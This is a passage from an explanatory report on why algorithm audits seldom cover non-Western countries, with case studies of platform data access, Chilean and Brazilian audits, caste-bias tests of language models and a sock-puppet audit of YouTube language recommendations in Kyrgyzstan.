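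Pairs of researchers tested each platform's official tools between October and December 2025, and colleagues checked the results in early 2026. The researchers gave each platform separate scores out of 100 for users' public posts and for advertising. NetLab UFRJ explains that a few main criteria account for 75 points. For posts, these are whether an API allows researchers to download data (weighted 30%), whether it covers all public content (30%), whether it is free (30%) and whether there is also a tool for people who can't program (10%). Each criterion earns full marks, half marks if only approved researchers qualify, or nothing. About two dozen smaller criteria share the other 25 points.

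X, for example, scores 65 for posts. Its API covers all public posts, which earns it 75 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 45 points, and the smaller criteria add about 20. It loses the points for free access and for a simple download tool. Charging thousands of dollars a month lowers its score by only 22.5 points and leaves it ahead of most other platforms, but the price could be the only thing that matters to a group with a small budget.

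The table gives the exact scores for X and the scoring bands for the others.

| | Brazil | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, posts | 81–100 | 81–100 | 81–100 |
| X, posts | 65 | 65 | 66 |
| TikTok, posts | 0 | 41–60 | 41–60 |
| Facebook and Instagram, posts | 1–20 | 1–20 | 1–20 |
| Facebook and Instagram, ads | 41–60 | 61–80 | 81–100 |
| YouTube, ads | 1–20 | 61–80 | 41–60 |
| TikTok, ads | 0 | 61–80 | 61–80 |
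| X, ads | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Access to posts is poor nearly everywhere, and Brazilians are not much worse off than Europeans except on TikTok. Six platforms, including WhatsApp, Snapchat and the Chinese-owned video app Kwai, offered no way to download posts in Brazil, the EU or the UK. X scored one point higher in the UK, apparently because its documentation is only in English, which meets the local-language criterion there but not in Brazil or the EU.

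The differences are large for advertising. Researchers can use Meta's API to collect every ad Facebook showed to users in the EU over the past year. In Brazil the same API returns only ads labelled as political or about social issues, and other ads are visible only while they are running. Santini, Leal and colleagues, who produced the index, argue that companies put their best tools where regulators press hardest. The UK's scores complicate this argument, because companies gave British researchers several of these tools without any British law requiring it. The team hypothesizes that this is the "Brussels Effect", in which EU rules change what companies do where those rules don't apply, but it found no comparable benefit for Brazil.

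Transparency rules also backfired in some cases. When Brazil's electoral court required platforms to publish details of political ads in 2024, Google stopped accepting such ads in the country. That ended nearly all structured access to current data on Google's ads there, although NetLab UFRJ found that political ads still got through. In the EU, the ad archives that X and Snapchat had set up to comply with the law returned no data when the team tested them.

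The index leaves out scraping, which is how most auditors work, and it covers no authoritarian state.

### Added dangers in Russia and China

Auditors in the United States or Brazil mainly have to fear the company they audit, while auditors in an authoritarian state also have to fear the government, especially if they work with foreigners.

Russia's 2012 law on "foreign agents" first applied to organisations that received foreign money and took part in loosely defined political activity. A 2022 law lets the justice ministry list anyone it considers to be under foreign influence, even without foreign funding. People on the list must label what they publish and report on their finances, and they cannot teach at state universities. The Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster, has been on the list since 2016.

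The 2015 law on "undesirable organisations" is harsher. It allows prosecutors to ban a foreign organisation without going to court, and anyone who takes part in a banned organisation's work again after a first penalty can go to prison. Russia banned Bard College, an American university, in 2021 and Yale in 2025, so a Russian who helped a Yale team with an audit would be taking a serious risk. In May 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Grigory Melkonyants, a leader of the election-monitoring group Golos, to five years for organising the work of a banned European network of election monitors. Golos's work was close to an audit, since it collected evidence of whether an official system worked as the state claimed.

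Even the searches an audit requires can now be illegal. Since September 2025 Russia has fined people who deliberately search online for material on the government's list of extremist content. Anyone inside the country who tested whether Yandex hides such material would have to search for it, and could be fined.

China's written limits on sending data abroad are milder than their reputation. Under rules from March 2024, data from academic cooperation can leave the country freely if it contains no personal information and no "important data", meaning information that could harm national security or social stability. A list of search results could probably be sent abroad under this exemption. Browsing records from volunteers might not be covered, since they can reveal a person's health or religion, and the rules for sensitive personal information are much stricter.

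Other Chinese laws are harder to predict. Organisations that carry out surveys for foreign clients need official permission. In 2023 police detained five Chinese employees of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and the Beijing authorities later fined the firm about $1.5 million for unapproved "foreign-related" investigations. A revised counter-espionage law took effect that July. It covers any documents or data related to national security and interests, but doesn't define either term. That year CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off foreign universities from some of its collections, including dissertations and statistical yearbooks, citing the data-export rules.

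None of the people in these cases was auditing an algorithm, but a government has punished similar work, and that may be enough to deter a cautious researcher. Still, some audits go ahead inside China. The Douyin experiments by Wen Shi and colleagues, for example, measured the variety and qualities of recommended news but did not test for censorship.

### Whether access explains the gap

Aleksandra Urman led both the 2023 paper and the later review of 176 audits, but the two seem to give conflicting explanations for the field's Western focus. The paper attributes it partly to unequal risk and access. The review, which covers only public-facing platforms, concludes that access can't explain why so few audits cover places outside the West.

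The review's argument is stronger on the choice of language. Google's terms of service are the same for a search in Hindi as for one in English, so a researcher in Zurich takes no greater legal risk by choosing Hindi. Closed APIs don't explain the choice either, since few auditors depend on APIs. They mostly supply what people posted, whereas an auditor usually needs to know what the algorithm showed users.

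Legal danger doesn't explain well which countries get audited. Russia is far more dangerous for researchers than Japan, yet more of the audits in the review cover Russia than Japan, all of them by authors based outside Russia. Danger may have kept researchers inside Russia from auditing, but it didn't stop researchers abroad. The known threats from companies against auditors also come largely from the United States and Germany, the two countries with the most audits. That is partly because more auditors work there, but it shows that a field can grow despite lawsuits.

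The number of audits also did not fall as platforms closed their data. It stayed high in 2023 and 2024, after TikTok had banned scraping and X had begun to charge for data. This is weaker evidence, because papers often appear a year or two after their authors collect the data.

Still, the review can't show that access makes no difference, because it left out the systems that outsiders can't reach, where access matters most. These include nearly all government systems. The review shows that a large gap remains when access is roughly equal, but not how much wider the gap becomes when access is unequal. Even the platforms it covers aren't all equally accessible. In China, an app may require a local phone number, which is tied to an identity document. This could help explain why the review found no audits of Weibo.

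The two claims are compatible if the obstacles mostly affect who becomes an auditor. A Swiss professor who could audit Google in Hindi may never think of it, while a doctoral student in Lucknow who does think of it may have no lawyer and no supervisor willing to approve the work. Legal risk would then indirectly reduce the number of Hindi audits, even though the searches are easy. This effect depends on well-protected researchers continuing to choose other subjects.

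The size of the effect is still a guess. The most direct way to measure it would be to survey researchers in India, Brazil and Japan about which audits they had abandoned and why. *When the Umpire is also a Player* shows that researchers at Indian institutes could scrape Amazon's Indian site and publish the results, so the obstacles there don't prevent every audit. On present evidence, legal risk and closed data explain much of why so few auditors work inside Russia and why researchers in Brazil can't study most advertising, but very little of why researchers who could safely test Google in Hindi or Japanese so rarely do.

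## The view that nobody is required or paid to audit

Outsiders can test a search engine without permission, but they can rarely test the software a ministry uses to score families unless the ministry gives them access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, of the Spanish auditing firm Eticas, argue that across the Global South no institution with power over such systems is required to have them audited, and that almost none will pay for an audit.

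Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that trained auditors are scarce everywhere, but argue that this is because "capacity follows funded demand". People learn to audit when somebody pays for audits, and somebody pays when an institution with leverage insists on them. In most of these countries, no law requires ministries to have their algorithms checked. The AI safety institutes that governments have recently founded study the most advanced models, and checking a welfare score is outside their mandate. Development banks and foundations finance many of the systems, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. If they are right, training courses alone would achieve little, because the graduates would have nobody to work for.

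### Fewer than twenty in ten years

Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments, or roughly ten to fifteen on their strictest definition. They include only work by outsiders, which excludes a developer's tests of its own product. They also distinguish full audits from lighter assessments, such as a study of a system's documents by people without access to its data or code.

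They name eight full audits. Eticas did three, all in Latin America. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires did a fourth, on software that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta. They reconstructed the system from its published methodology and found contaminated training data. The other four are a court-ordered examination of facial recognition in Buenos Aires and three academic tests of commercial face and speech services in India. Two of the Eticas reports have not been released, so only six of the audits are public.

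The total is below twenty only if each organisation's set of assessments counts as one. Counting every system separately gives more than 35 audits and assessments. GobLab, a laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University in Chile, has assessed more than a dozen government models since 2021, and Eticas has assessed 13 systems in Africa and Asia with GIZ, the German development agency. LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under India's rural jobs scheme and broke down delays and rejections by caste. The list also includes a documentary study of a Colombian welfare algorithm but omits a similar one from Chile, *AI and Inclusion*, by the Latin American digital-rights group Derechos Digitales.

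Galdon Clavell and Magaard compare their total with the 234 algorithms that a 2024 inventory found in Latin America's public sector. The inventory's compilers often couldn't tell which were still in use or who ran them. The comparison is loose, because the audits include commercial services in India and a private company's hospital software in Brazil. Only two of the six published audits, those in Salta and Buenos Aires, examined a Latin American government's own system, and two is less than 1% of 234. Adding the Chilean and Colombian assessments would bring the share to around 6%, if all those systems are in the inventory.

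That is very little scrutiny, but there is no comparable figure for Europe or the United States. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite 524 British firms that sell AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI can be trusted. That count doesn't show how many British government algorithms have been audited.

### The child-welfare audit

Between 2019 and 2020 Eticas audited a national model that ranks children by risk so that local offices can offer their families help. An international institution that had financed the system prompted the audit, and Eticas got unusually broad access to the data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that had commissioned the report never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard released the main findings in July 2026 without naming the country.

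It was almost certainly Chile. Derechos Digitales reports that the designers of Chile's Child Alert System used 280 variables and data on 3.9 million children, the same numbers that Eticas reports. Officials told the group's researchers that Eticas had been brought in to audit the system with money from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends to governments in the region. The match is less close on who funded the model, because Derechos Digitales describes a tender by the Chilean ministry and mentions no foreign funder for building it.

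The model combines records from seven official sources, including schools, the census and the child protection agency, and produces a new list each month. Children in the top 5% trigger an alert. In the Chilean pilot, which covered twelve municipalities, a case manager then tried to contact the family, which could refuse.

Eticas's most serious objection was to the outcome the model predicts. The government wanted to find children whose rights were at risk, but no database records that directly. The designers tested five proxies and chose removal from the family into a protection programme because the model could predict it best. Many mistreated children never enter such a programme, sometimes because their cases never reach the agency. The model therefore finds children who resemble the agency's past cases, and these may not be the children in most danger. Figures in the Chilean study suggest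 that this difference matters. Of the four- and five-year-olds who died within two years, from any cause, one version of the model had placed only 4.8% in its top 5%, about what chance would produce. For 14- and 15-year-olds, the figure was 25%.

The model's headline score was an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.94. This means that, given one randomly chosen child who was later removed and one who wasn't, the model scores the removed child higher 94% of the time. AUC measures how well the model ranks children overall, not how well it performs at the cut-off that triggers an alert. At that cut-off, the model flagged 73% of the children who were later removed. Eticas recommended that the ministry give caseworkers the 73% figure instead of the AUC.

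Neither number tells a caseworker how many alerts are right. The published figures allow a rough estimate, since about 3 children in 1,000 were removed. For 100,000 children:

- About 300 will be removed from their families.
- The model flags the top 5%, which is 5,000 children.
- It catches 73% of the 300, which is 219 children.
- The share of flagged children who are true cases is 219 ÷ 5,000, or about 4%.

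The other 4,781 flagged children would not have been removed, and 81 children who were removed would have had no alert. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. A flagged child is still about 15 times as likely to be removed as the average child, and an offer of voluntary help may do little harm to a family that doesn't need it. The designers made a similar argument. But a caseworker who has heard only the 73% figure could easily assume that most flagged families are close to losing a child.

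Eticas also found that the model predicted high risk for citizens 1.62 times as often as for foreign children, many of whom have no national identity number and so leave few records. Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely as others to get a high score. Indigenous children scored higher than others even though the designers had left indigenous status out of the model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't give actual removal rates for these groups, so some of the gaps may reflect real differences in risk.

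Outsiders learned part of this without the audit. Derechos Digitales used Chile's transparency law to obtain the designers' own report, which described the choice of stand-in, the shortage of data on fathers, and the decision to score 16- and 17-year-olds with a model trained only on younger children. But the ministry refused to release a breakdown of flagged children by sex, age, income or migrant status, saying this might identify them. The unreleased audit could have added those comparisons to the public record.

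### Robot Laura

Eticas's other detailed case is Robot Laura, a Brazilian company's system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit and published it in full. According to the bank, the company took part voluntarily.

The system uses five sets of vital signs taken over 24 hours, along with details such as age, sex and ward, to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Each hospital's medical team sets the minimum score that triggers an alert. Eticas obtained 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil, removed the few minors, and compared the alerts with the deaths. The table gives the counts from the Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021). Precision is the share of flagged patients who died.

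| Group | Patients flagged | Flagged patients who died | Precision | Deaths without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–39 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 1 of 12 |
| Men 18–39 | 28 | 19 | 68% | 1 of 20 |
| Women 40–59 | 114 | 48 | 42% | 4 of 52 |
| Men 40–59 | 102 | 58 | 57% | 2 of 60 |
| Women 60 and over | 256 | 116 | 45% | 6 of 122 |
| Men 60 and over | 290 | 146 | 50% | 9 of 155 |

The system flagged about twice as many patients as died, a deliberate choice that keeps missed deaths rare. Its alerts were least precise for women aged 18 to 39. Eticas concluded that the system underestimates their risk and advised the company to warn hospital staff.

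That conclusion is doubtful. Low precision means more false alarms, so if anything the system overestimated the danger to young women. It flagged 28 young women when 12 died, and 28 young men when 20 died. Only missed deaths could show that it underestimates risk, and in this age group it missed one woman and one man. The figures for ages 40 to 59 also look worse for women, but they are based on six missed deaths. The precision figures are also hard to interpret, because a patient who survived thanks to an alert counts as a false alarm.

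Readers can check the conclusion only because the bank published the counts, but outsiders have no way to check the child-welfare audit. The funder also influenced what Eticas examined. Eticas agreed with the IDB to test for bias only by sex and age. The pandemic limited fieldwork.

### Samagra Vedika

Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a government system in the Indian state of Telangana, without a commission from its owner. Samagra Vedika is an entity-resolution system, which decides whether records in different databases belong to the same person. A poor household could lose a benefit if, for example, a wrong match made it appear to own somebody else's car. Amnesty was denied access, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount, and in 2024 it published its methodology and human rights findings instead. Without access, it could not measure how often the software matches the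 wrong people.

Amnesty had the money and staff for an audit but no right to see the system, so this case is better evidence that nobody is required to allow audits than that nobody pays for them. Another team in Telangana, which maps crops from satellite data, willingly shared its work when Eticas assessed it with GIZ. Errors in a crop map would presumably embarrass a government less than errors in deciding who gets welfare.

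### Funding conditions as a remedy

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders' grant and loan contracts for AI systems to require an independent evaluation, paid for from the project's own budget. The evaluation would be more demanding for systems with more power over people, and it would examine what happened to the people affected as well as the model. The contract would guarantee, before anyone knew the results, that they would be published. Governments could put the same clauses into their own purchasing contracts.

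People who hold this view take their main precedent from medicine. In 2005 medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance, and registrations on the main American register tripled within two years. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, but the fall suggests that researchers had been leaving out unwelcome results.

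Eticas would gain from this remedy. Its commercial arm sells audits, its nonprofit arm published the paper, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithm auditors. The paper discloses all of this. Most of the paper's evidence also comes from Eticas's work, and its main audience, the development funders, includes the firm's past clients. These are reasons to look for independent support, though they don't make the argument wrong.

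In its article on Robot Laura, the IDB wrote that auditing should be a requirement for systems that directly affect people's well-being. It also published an auditing guide, *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (Aránguiz Villagrán, 2022), though the guide thanks Eticas for early discussions. In a 2020 document, the bank recommended regular audits of social programmes and named Child Alert as an example. If the match with Chile is right, the bank had already paid for an audit of that system, and the report is still unpublished.

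Chile also shows what funding can achieve when audits aren't required. The Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial's *Ethical Algorithms* describes how GobLab's director approached the IDB's innovation laboratory for funding. Chile's research agency paid for GobLab's tools for measuring bias and documenting algorithms. The two ministries that launched the tools invited public bodies to try them but didn't require it, according to the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Ministerios de Ciencia y Hacienda lanzan herramientas para un desarrollo responsable*. In *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno*, the parliamentary adviser Guerra (2026) found that Chile still relied mainly on non-binding guidance for the state's use of AI. Voluntary work has produced more than a dozen assessments there, probably more than in any other Latin American country. However, GobLab is not a complete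 outsider, since it helped design the Child Alert model.

Funders may also avoid the systems that most need an audit. The 13 systems that Eticas assessed with GIZ included tools for spotting cashew disease, estimating coffee yields and predicting landslides. None was used to decide who gets a benefit or whom the police should stop. Of Eticas's three audits in Latin America, the published one covered a company that had volunteered, and the two unreleased ones covered national government systems. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a development bank has a reason not to embarrass a government it lends to. Chile's president had promised the Child Alert System in his campaign and announced it again on his first day in office. A publication clause signed in advance would help, provided governments still accepted the money.

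Funders have less leverage in large countries than the argument implies. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year worldwide. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion for 2024 to 2028, or some $850 million a year, with less than 0.5% set aside for oversight. Conditions on foreign grants might change a great deal in Rwanda or Uganda, but in Brazil and India a requirement to audit would have to come mainly from the government's own budget and purchasing rules.

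New York City does require employers to publish yearly bias audits of their hiring algorithms, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite research finding that fewer than 5% of the employers covered had done so. They use this finding to criticise badly designed rules, but it also suggests that a duty to audit does little unless someone enforces it.

The lack of a requirement cannot explain the gap in audits of platforms either. University researchers have published dozens of audits of Google that no law required. It is a much stronger explanation for closed government systems, where an audit cannot begin until someone in authority agrees to it.

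### Money or skills

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide* gives more weight to skills and institutions. Dias wrote the February 2026 report for the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, researchers and campaign groups, and interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. They described expensive training, few university courses, and skilled people who leave for better pay abroad. Certification bodies lacked the staff to take on AI. Many practitioners named a shortage of computing power as a major obstacle. One well-known test of 30 language models, for example, cost $38,001 in access fees and used about 19,500 hours of specialised processor time.

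Testing a large language model on thousands of questions takes powerful hardware, but an ordinary laptop could handle the 2,874 hospital records from the Robot Laura audit. Most of the government systems that Galdon Clavell and Magaard discuss are closer to the hospital case, and for those, getting access to the records is harder than processing them.

Dias also reports evidence that fits the Eticas view. One interviewee said that companies in the Global South that pay for such checks mostly have foreign clients and do it because of rules such as the European Union's AI Act. Skilled people also leave for better pay, as one would expect if there is little paid work at home. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because Dias thanks Galdon Clavell and another member of Eticas. But Dias names obstacles that a funding clause would not remove. Some governments fear that strict AI rules would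 provoke trade threats like those the European Union has faced, and the poorest governments have more urgent uses for their money and staff.

Eticas's own experience suggests that skills matter more than the firm argues. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that its audits in the Global South were cheap, though they give no prices, and that the firm had learned where to look from several hundred earlier audits and assessments. A new team in Kampala would not have that experience. If funders required audits tomorrow, the quickest way to comply would be to hire a European firm, and the skills would develop in Europe. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognise this risk and say that the capacity must be built where the systems run. For that to happen, funders would also have to set conditions on who does the audits, and auditors would need the training that Dias recommends.

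## The view that audits ask Western questions

Even if funders and governments required audits, auditors would still have to decide what to look for. A test that varies one trait at a time, such as race or gender, can find bias only along the traits its designer thought to vary. *Empire Amplifier*, an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan by Nel Escher, Bakyt Yrysov and colleagues, argues that concerns from outside the West usually go uninvestigated because Western academics set the agenda. If that is right, auditors could cover more countries and still miss much of what worries people there.

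### Race, gender and party politics

Platform audits examine gender and race far more often than religion or caste. Five of the race studies that Urman and colleagues reviewed sorted people into just two groups, either white and non-white or white and Black. Those groups suit a study of American housing ads but are little use in Bishkek, the Kyrgyz capital. When Escher's team studied who appeared in YouTube videos there, a Kyrgyz co-author chose the categories: Kyrgyz, other Central Asian, from the Caucasus, Slavic and other.

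Audits of political bias often compare Republicans with Democrats, and companies run similar tests on their own products. In October 2025 OpenAI said its GPT-5 model showed 30% less political bias than its earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported the result in the context of an American dispute over a presidential order to keep "woke" AI out of government. A lower score on that test doesn't show how the model treats Hindus and Muslims.

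Some researchers trace the choice of categories to colonial rule. *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (Das, Guha and colleagues, 2024) audits Bengali software that rates text as positive or negative, and uses "colonial impulse" to describe systems that classify people without regard to their social context. Colonial archives often ranked people by group, and software that learns from such records can repeat the ranking. Decolonial research, as Escher and colleagues practise it, starts from what formerly colonised people want to know. It can still use Western methods, and Escher and colleagues used a standard one in their own audit.

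### What an audit in India would need

The fullest statement of the problem is *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021). The Google Research team interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers with long experience of marginalised Indian communities. They concluded that the usual tests of fairness could go wrong in India at several points, starting with the groups that auditors compare.

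Caste is a ranked social group that people are born into and usually marry within. Dalits, whom the system places at the bottom, make up about 17% of the Indian population, and Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples, make up another 8%. An audit might also need to consider religion, class, disability, or whether someone comes from the north-east, whose people face racist abuse.

Auditors rarely know a person's group directly, so they infer it from a stand-in, and the stand-ins used in the US often work poorly elsewhere. A US postcode often indicates race because segregation left neighbourhoods fairly uniform, whereas many Indian postcodes contain slums next to expensive houses. Surnames often reveal caste or religion, but India has no large public dataset of names like the one from the US census. Some stand-ins also mean different things in different parts of India. One interviewee said that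 a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but that in a village its owner is "the richest in town".

The records may also describe the wrong person. Women often borrow phones, and men often answer surveys for the women in their household. One interviewee had studied women who took out loans in male relatives' names because they expected the credit scoring to be biased against women. An audit of the lender would count these borrowers as men and could miss the bias they were avoiding.

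Even the standard of fairness may differ. American research often asks whether equally qualified people from different groups have the same chance of success, an idea with roots in US law. India's constitution provides for quotas, known as reservations, for disadvantaged groups. These standards can conflict. Suppose a college has 100 places and 200 qualified applicants, 20 of whom are Dalits. A program that admits half of each group takes 10 Dalits and 90 others, which passes the American test but is illegal if the law reserves 15 places for Dalits.

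Sambasivan and colleagues don't think adding caste to the usual tests would be enough. They warn that adapting only the models "can be window dressing". If software cuts off a family's welfare payments and nobody in the village knows why or where to complain, equal error rates across castes hardly help the family. They want affected communities to help define the problem, and they want journalists, courts and researchers who can challenge the people running the system.

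These views come from experts speaking on behalf of others, and the team conducted every interview in English. The study did not measure bias in any system, but other researchers have since begun to do so.

### Caste in tests of language models

Caste is less neglected than it was in 2021, at least in tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues audited OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for caste and religious bias in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, and *DECASTE* and *IndiCASA* (2025) added further tests. *ImplicitBBQ*, by Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) at institutes in Hyderabad and Kharagpur, is especially useful because it tests caste alongside more familiar traits.

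It adapts a widely used multiple-choice test. Each question describes two people and asks, for example, which of them is the criminal, without giving enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The new version hints at a person's group instead of naming it. One person might wear a janeu, a thread that marks a Brahmin, a member of the highest caste.

The bias score is how often a model picks one of the two people, multiplied by how far its picks lean towards the stereotype. If a model picks somebody in 80% of cases and 90% of those picks fit the stereotype, the lean is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 and the score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A score of 0 means no lean, and 1 means the model always chooses the stereotype.

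Across eight models that anyone can download, the average score was 0.60 for caste, 0.43 for social class, 0.30 for age, 0.15 for region and 0.11 for religion. Vedula and colleagues' claim that gender is the least affected trait is doubtful, because three of the eight models scored above 0.3 on it. Those three scores alone would put gender's average above religion's, unless other models leaned against the stereotype.

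The results for questions that named the groups outright fit the critics' argument better. On these questions, the models averaged only 0.05 across all traits, but three of them scored between 0.39 and 0.48 on caste. Developers may have trained their models to avoid stereotypes about the groups that researchers usually test. Escher and colleagues similarly argue that platform companies have fixed some of the biases that audits exposed, so Western users have probably benefited most. However, only ten people in India checked whether the clues signalled caste, which weakens the caste figures. Two small commercial models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did much better, with caste scores of 0.23 and 0.15 when the questions gave only clues.

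Audits need a different design, as well as another category, to detect some harms. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) took real profiles from an Indian matrimonial site, varied the caste and income in them, and asked five families of models to rate possible matches. The models rated same-caste matches up to about 30% higher than others. Ratings fell as the distance between castes grew, with an extra penalty for Dalits, a pattern that a comparison of only two groups could not have shown.

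Not all of the ladder is clearly bias. The prompts had the models judge matches from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a given caste, including how socially acceptable each match would be. In a 2012 survey, only about 5% of Indian marriages were between people of different castes. A model that predicted disapproval may have been accurate, though a matchmaking service that relied on its ratings would still help keep castes apart.

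Other harms are discovered only because somebody runs into them. In *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*, Christopher describes a sociologist, Dhiraj Singha, who asked ChatGPT to polish the English in a fellowship application. ChatGPT also changed his surname, which signals a Dalit background, to Sharma, a high-caste name. In a small, informal test in the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), Google's Gemini deleted the word "Dalit" when asked to polish an email from "a Dalit researcher". A test that looks for stereotypes would probably count that edit as neutral. Latanya Sweeney's audit of arrest ads also began by accident, so it matters who is able to notice such harms and follow them up.

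### The Kyrgyz YouTube audit

Escher and colleagues built their test around a community's worries. Kyrgyzstan belonged to the Russian Empire and then to the Soviet Union, where Russian was a compulsory school subject, and Russian is still an official language. In an earlier study, members of the team spent about eight months with 15 Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, who had 46 children between them. Parents worried that their children preferred Russian to Kyrgyz, and they often blamed YouTube. Of 74 videos that the researchers saw children watch, 70 were in Russian. After one family blocked popular Russian bloggers, the children watched almost entirely in English. Parents wanted to know whether YouTube was steering their children away from Kyrgyz and what they could do about it if it was.

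To find out, the team ran a sock-puppet audit on machines in Kyrgyzstan. They set each puppet's preferred language to Kyrgyz and used each puppet only once, so that one trial couldn't affect the next. Students at a Bishkek university labelled the languages in all 10,741 different videos by hand, because no public software could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz. Two students checked each video, and a third settled any disagreement.

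The first experiment recorded the top six videos on the homepage of a user with no viewing history. The team ran it 232 times each in Bishkek and in Kochkor, a village 200 km away. About 23% of people in Bishkek are native Russian speakers, against 0.06% in the region around Kochkor. In Bishkek, Russian and Kyrgyz videos appeared about equally often. In Kochkor, the odds that a video was in Russian were 1.15 times the odds that it was in Kyrgyz, a difference that could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the village got much the same mix as the capital, although hardly anyone there grows up speaking Russian.

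For the search experiment, the team took 59 search terms popular with children and 85 popular with adults from Google Trends. They entered each term in its original form, in Russian, and in Kyrgyz, and recorded the top ten results of all 432 searches. About 71% of the children's original terms were in Russian, compared with 31% of the adults', and the children's terms returned mostly Russian videos. Translating a term into Kyrgyz made Kyrgyz results more likely, but across all versions of the searches, the odds of a Kyrgyz result were still 0.12 times as high for children's topics as for adults'.

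That comparison partly reflects what people asked for. The children's list includes "Russian fairy tales" and the Russian cartoon *Masha and the Bear*, while the adults' list includes "Kyrgyz film" and "songs in Kyrgyz". The results for 52 terms that look the same in Russian and Kyrgyz, such as Harry Potter and Minecraft, are better evidence about YouTube itself. For these terms, the odds of a Russian result were nearly five times those of a Kyrgyz one.

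In the browsing experiment, each puppet watched ten videos to establish its tastes and then took eight random steps through YouTube's recommendations. The team ran between 41 and 47 trials for each of four personas. Puppets that had watched Russian children's videos got mostly Russian recommendations at every step, and those that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults got mostly Kyrgyz ones. Only the puppets that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos were led away from the language they started with. Kyrgyz was the most common language at the first step, but by the eighth the odds of an English video were 1.75 times those of a Kyrgyz one, and the odds of a wordless video were 1.6 times those of a Kyrgyz one. These puppets also got fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new users did. The parents were right that YouTube draws children away from Kyrgyz, though in this experiment it was English and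 wordless videos that overtook Kyrgyz ones, not Russian videos.

The team had seen adults and children share a phone or television in many homes, so it then tested how sharing affected recommendations. A puppet watched ten videos as an adult, paused for five minutes, and watched ten more as a child. If the adult had watched Kyrgyz videos, the child got more Kyrgyz recommendations at all eight steps than a child with a separate device, even if the child sharing the device had watched Russian videos. When both the adult and the child had watched Kyrgyz videos, more recommendations were in Kyrgyz than in either Russian or English at every step. Many of the most frequent recommendations were Kyrgyz films that could appeal to the whole family. An auditor who assumed that each person had a separate device would not have thought to test this.

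Escher and colleagues therefore advise parents to share a device with their children instead of buying them their own, and to translate a child's request into Kyrgyz before searching. They also suggest playlists of Kyrgyz videos, which they didn't test. The experiments used a desktop browser, so the effects may differ on phones and televisions.

The audit doesn't establish why YouTube behaves this way. A shortage of Kyrgyz videos isn't enough to explain it, because just two channels offer more than 1,300 hours for children. Escher and colleagues add that if YouTube only followed the supply of videos, it would recommend mostly English ones. But it may follow what other people in the region watch, and many of them watch in Russian. The team lists popularity among the possible causes and argues that finding the cause wouldn't excuse the effect.

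### Repeating the audit in Algeria

Escher and colleagues tried the same audit in Algeria, a former French colony, and expected to find YouTube promoting French. The videos YouTube recommended most often were recitations of surahs, the chapters of the Quran. The team decided they could not interpret this result without knowing more about local concerns.

Escher and colleagues were looking for a former coloniser's language crowding out a local one, and Quranic recitation didn't fit that pattern. A religious parent might welcome it, while a Berber-speaking family might think Arabic threatens its language more than French does. The team could count the videos, but it hadn't spent eight months doing fieldwork in Algeria to learn which counts mattered. The question came from Kyrgyz families and was still foreign in Algeria, even though both countries had been colonies. The team also tried to repeat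 the audit in Haiti and Ukraine but reports no results from either.

### Speed and comparison

Auditors can't spend eight months with families in every country. Hand-labelling adds to the work, and *IndiCASA* acknowledges that tests that depend on human annotators are hard to scale, especially in languages with few digital resources. In Kyrgyzstan, though, labelling was fairly cheap. At nine cents a video and two videos a minute, labelling each of the 10,741 videos twice comes to about $1,900 and 180 hours, before any tie-breaks.

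The fieldwork took much longer, but not every audit needs its own fieldwork. Escher and colleagues recommend using existing research about a community or working with local partners. Sambasivan and colleagues drew on 36 one-hour interviews and published sources to produce their list of Indian groups and harms. This kind of research is probably enough to avoid the most obvious mistakes, though perhaps not to discover something as specific as the effect of sharing a phone.

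Local audits are harder to compare. Nobody can say whether YouTube's treatment of Kyrgyz is better or worse than a chatbot's treatment of Dalits. *ImplicitBBQ* partly addresses this by putting caste into the same kind of question as age and gender and scoring all of them on one scale. But a shared format limits what auditors can find. This one could not have detected ChatGPT changing Singha's surname. Vedula and colleagues also had to drop race, a familiar category, because annotators didn't agree on any clue for it. Auditors could use a common set of questions in every country and add local ones, though only the common questions would allow comparisons.

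### Who decides what is local

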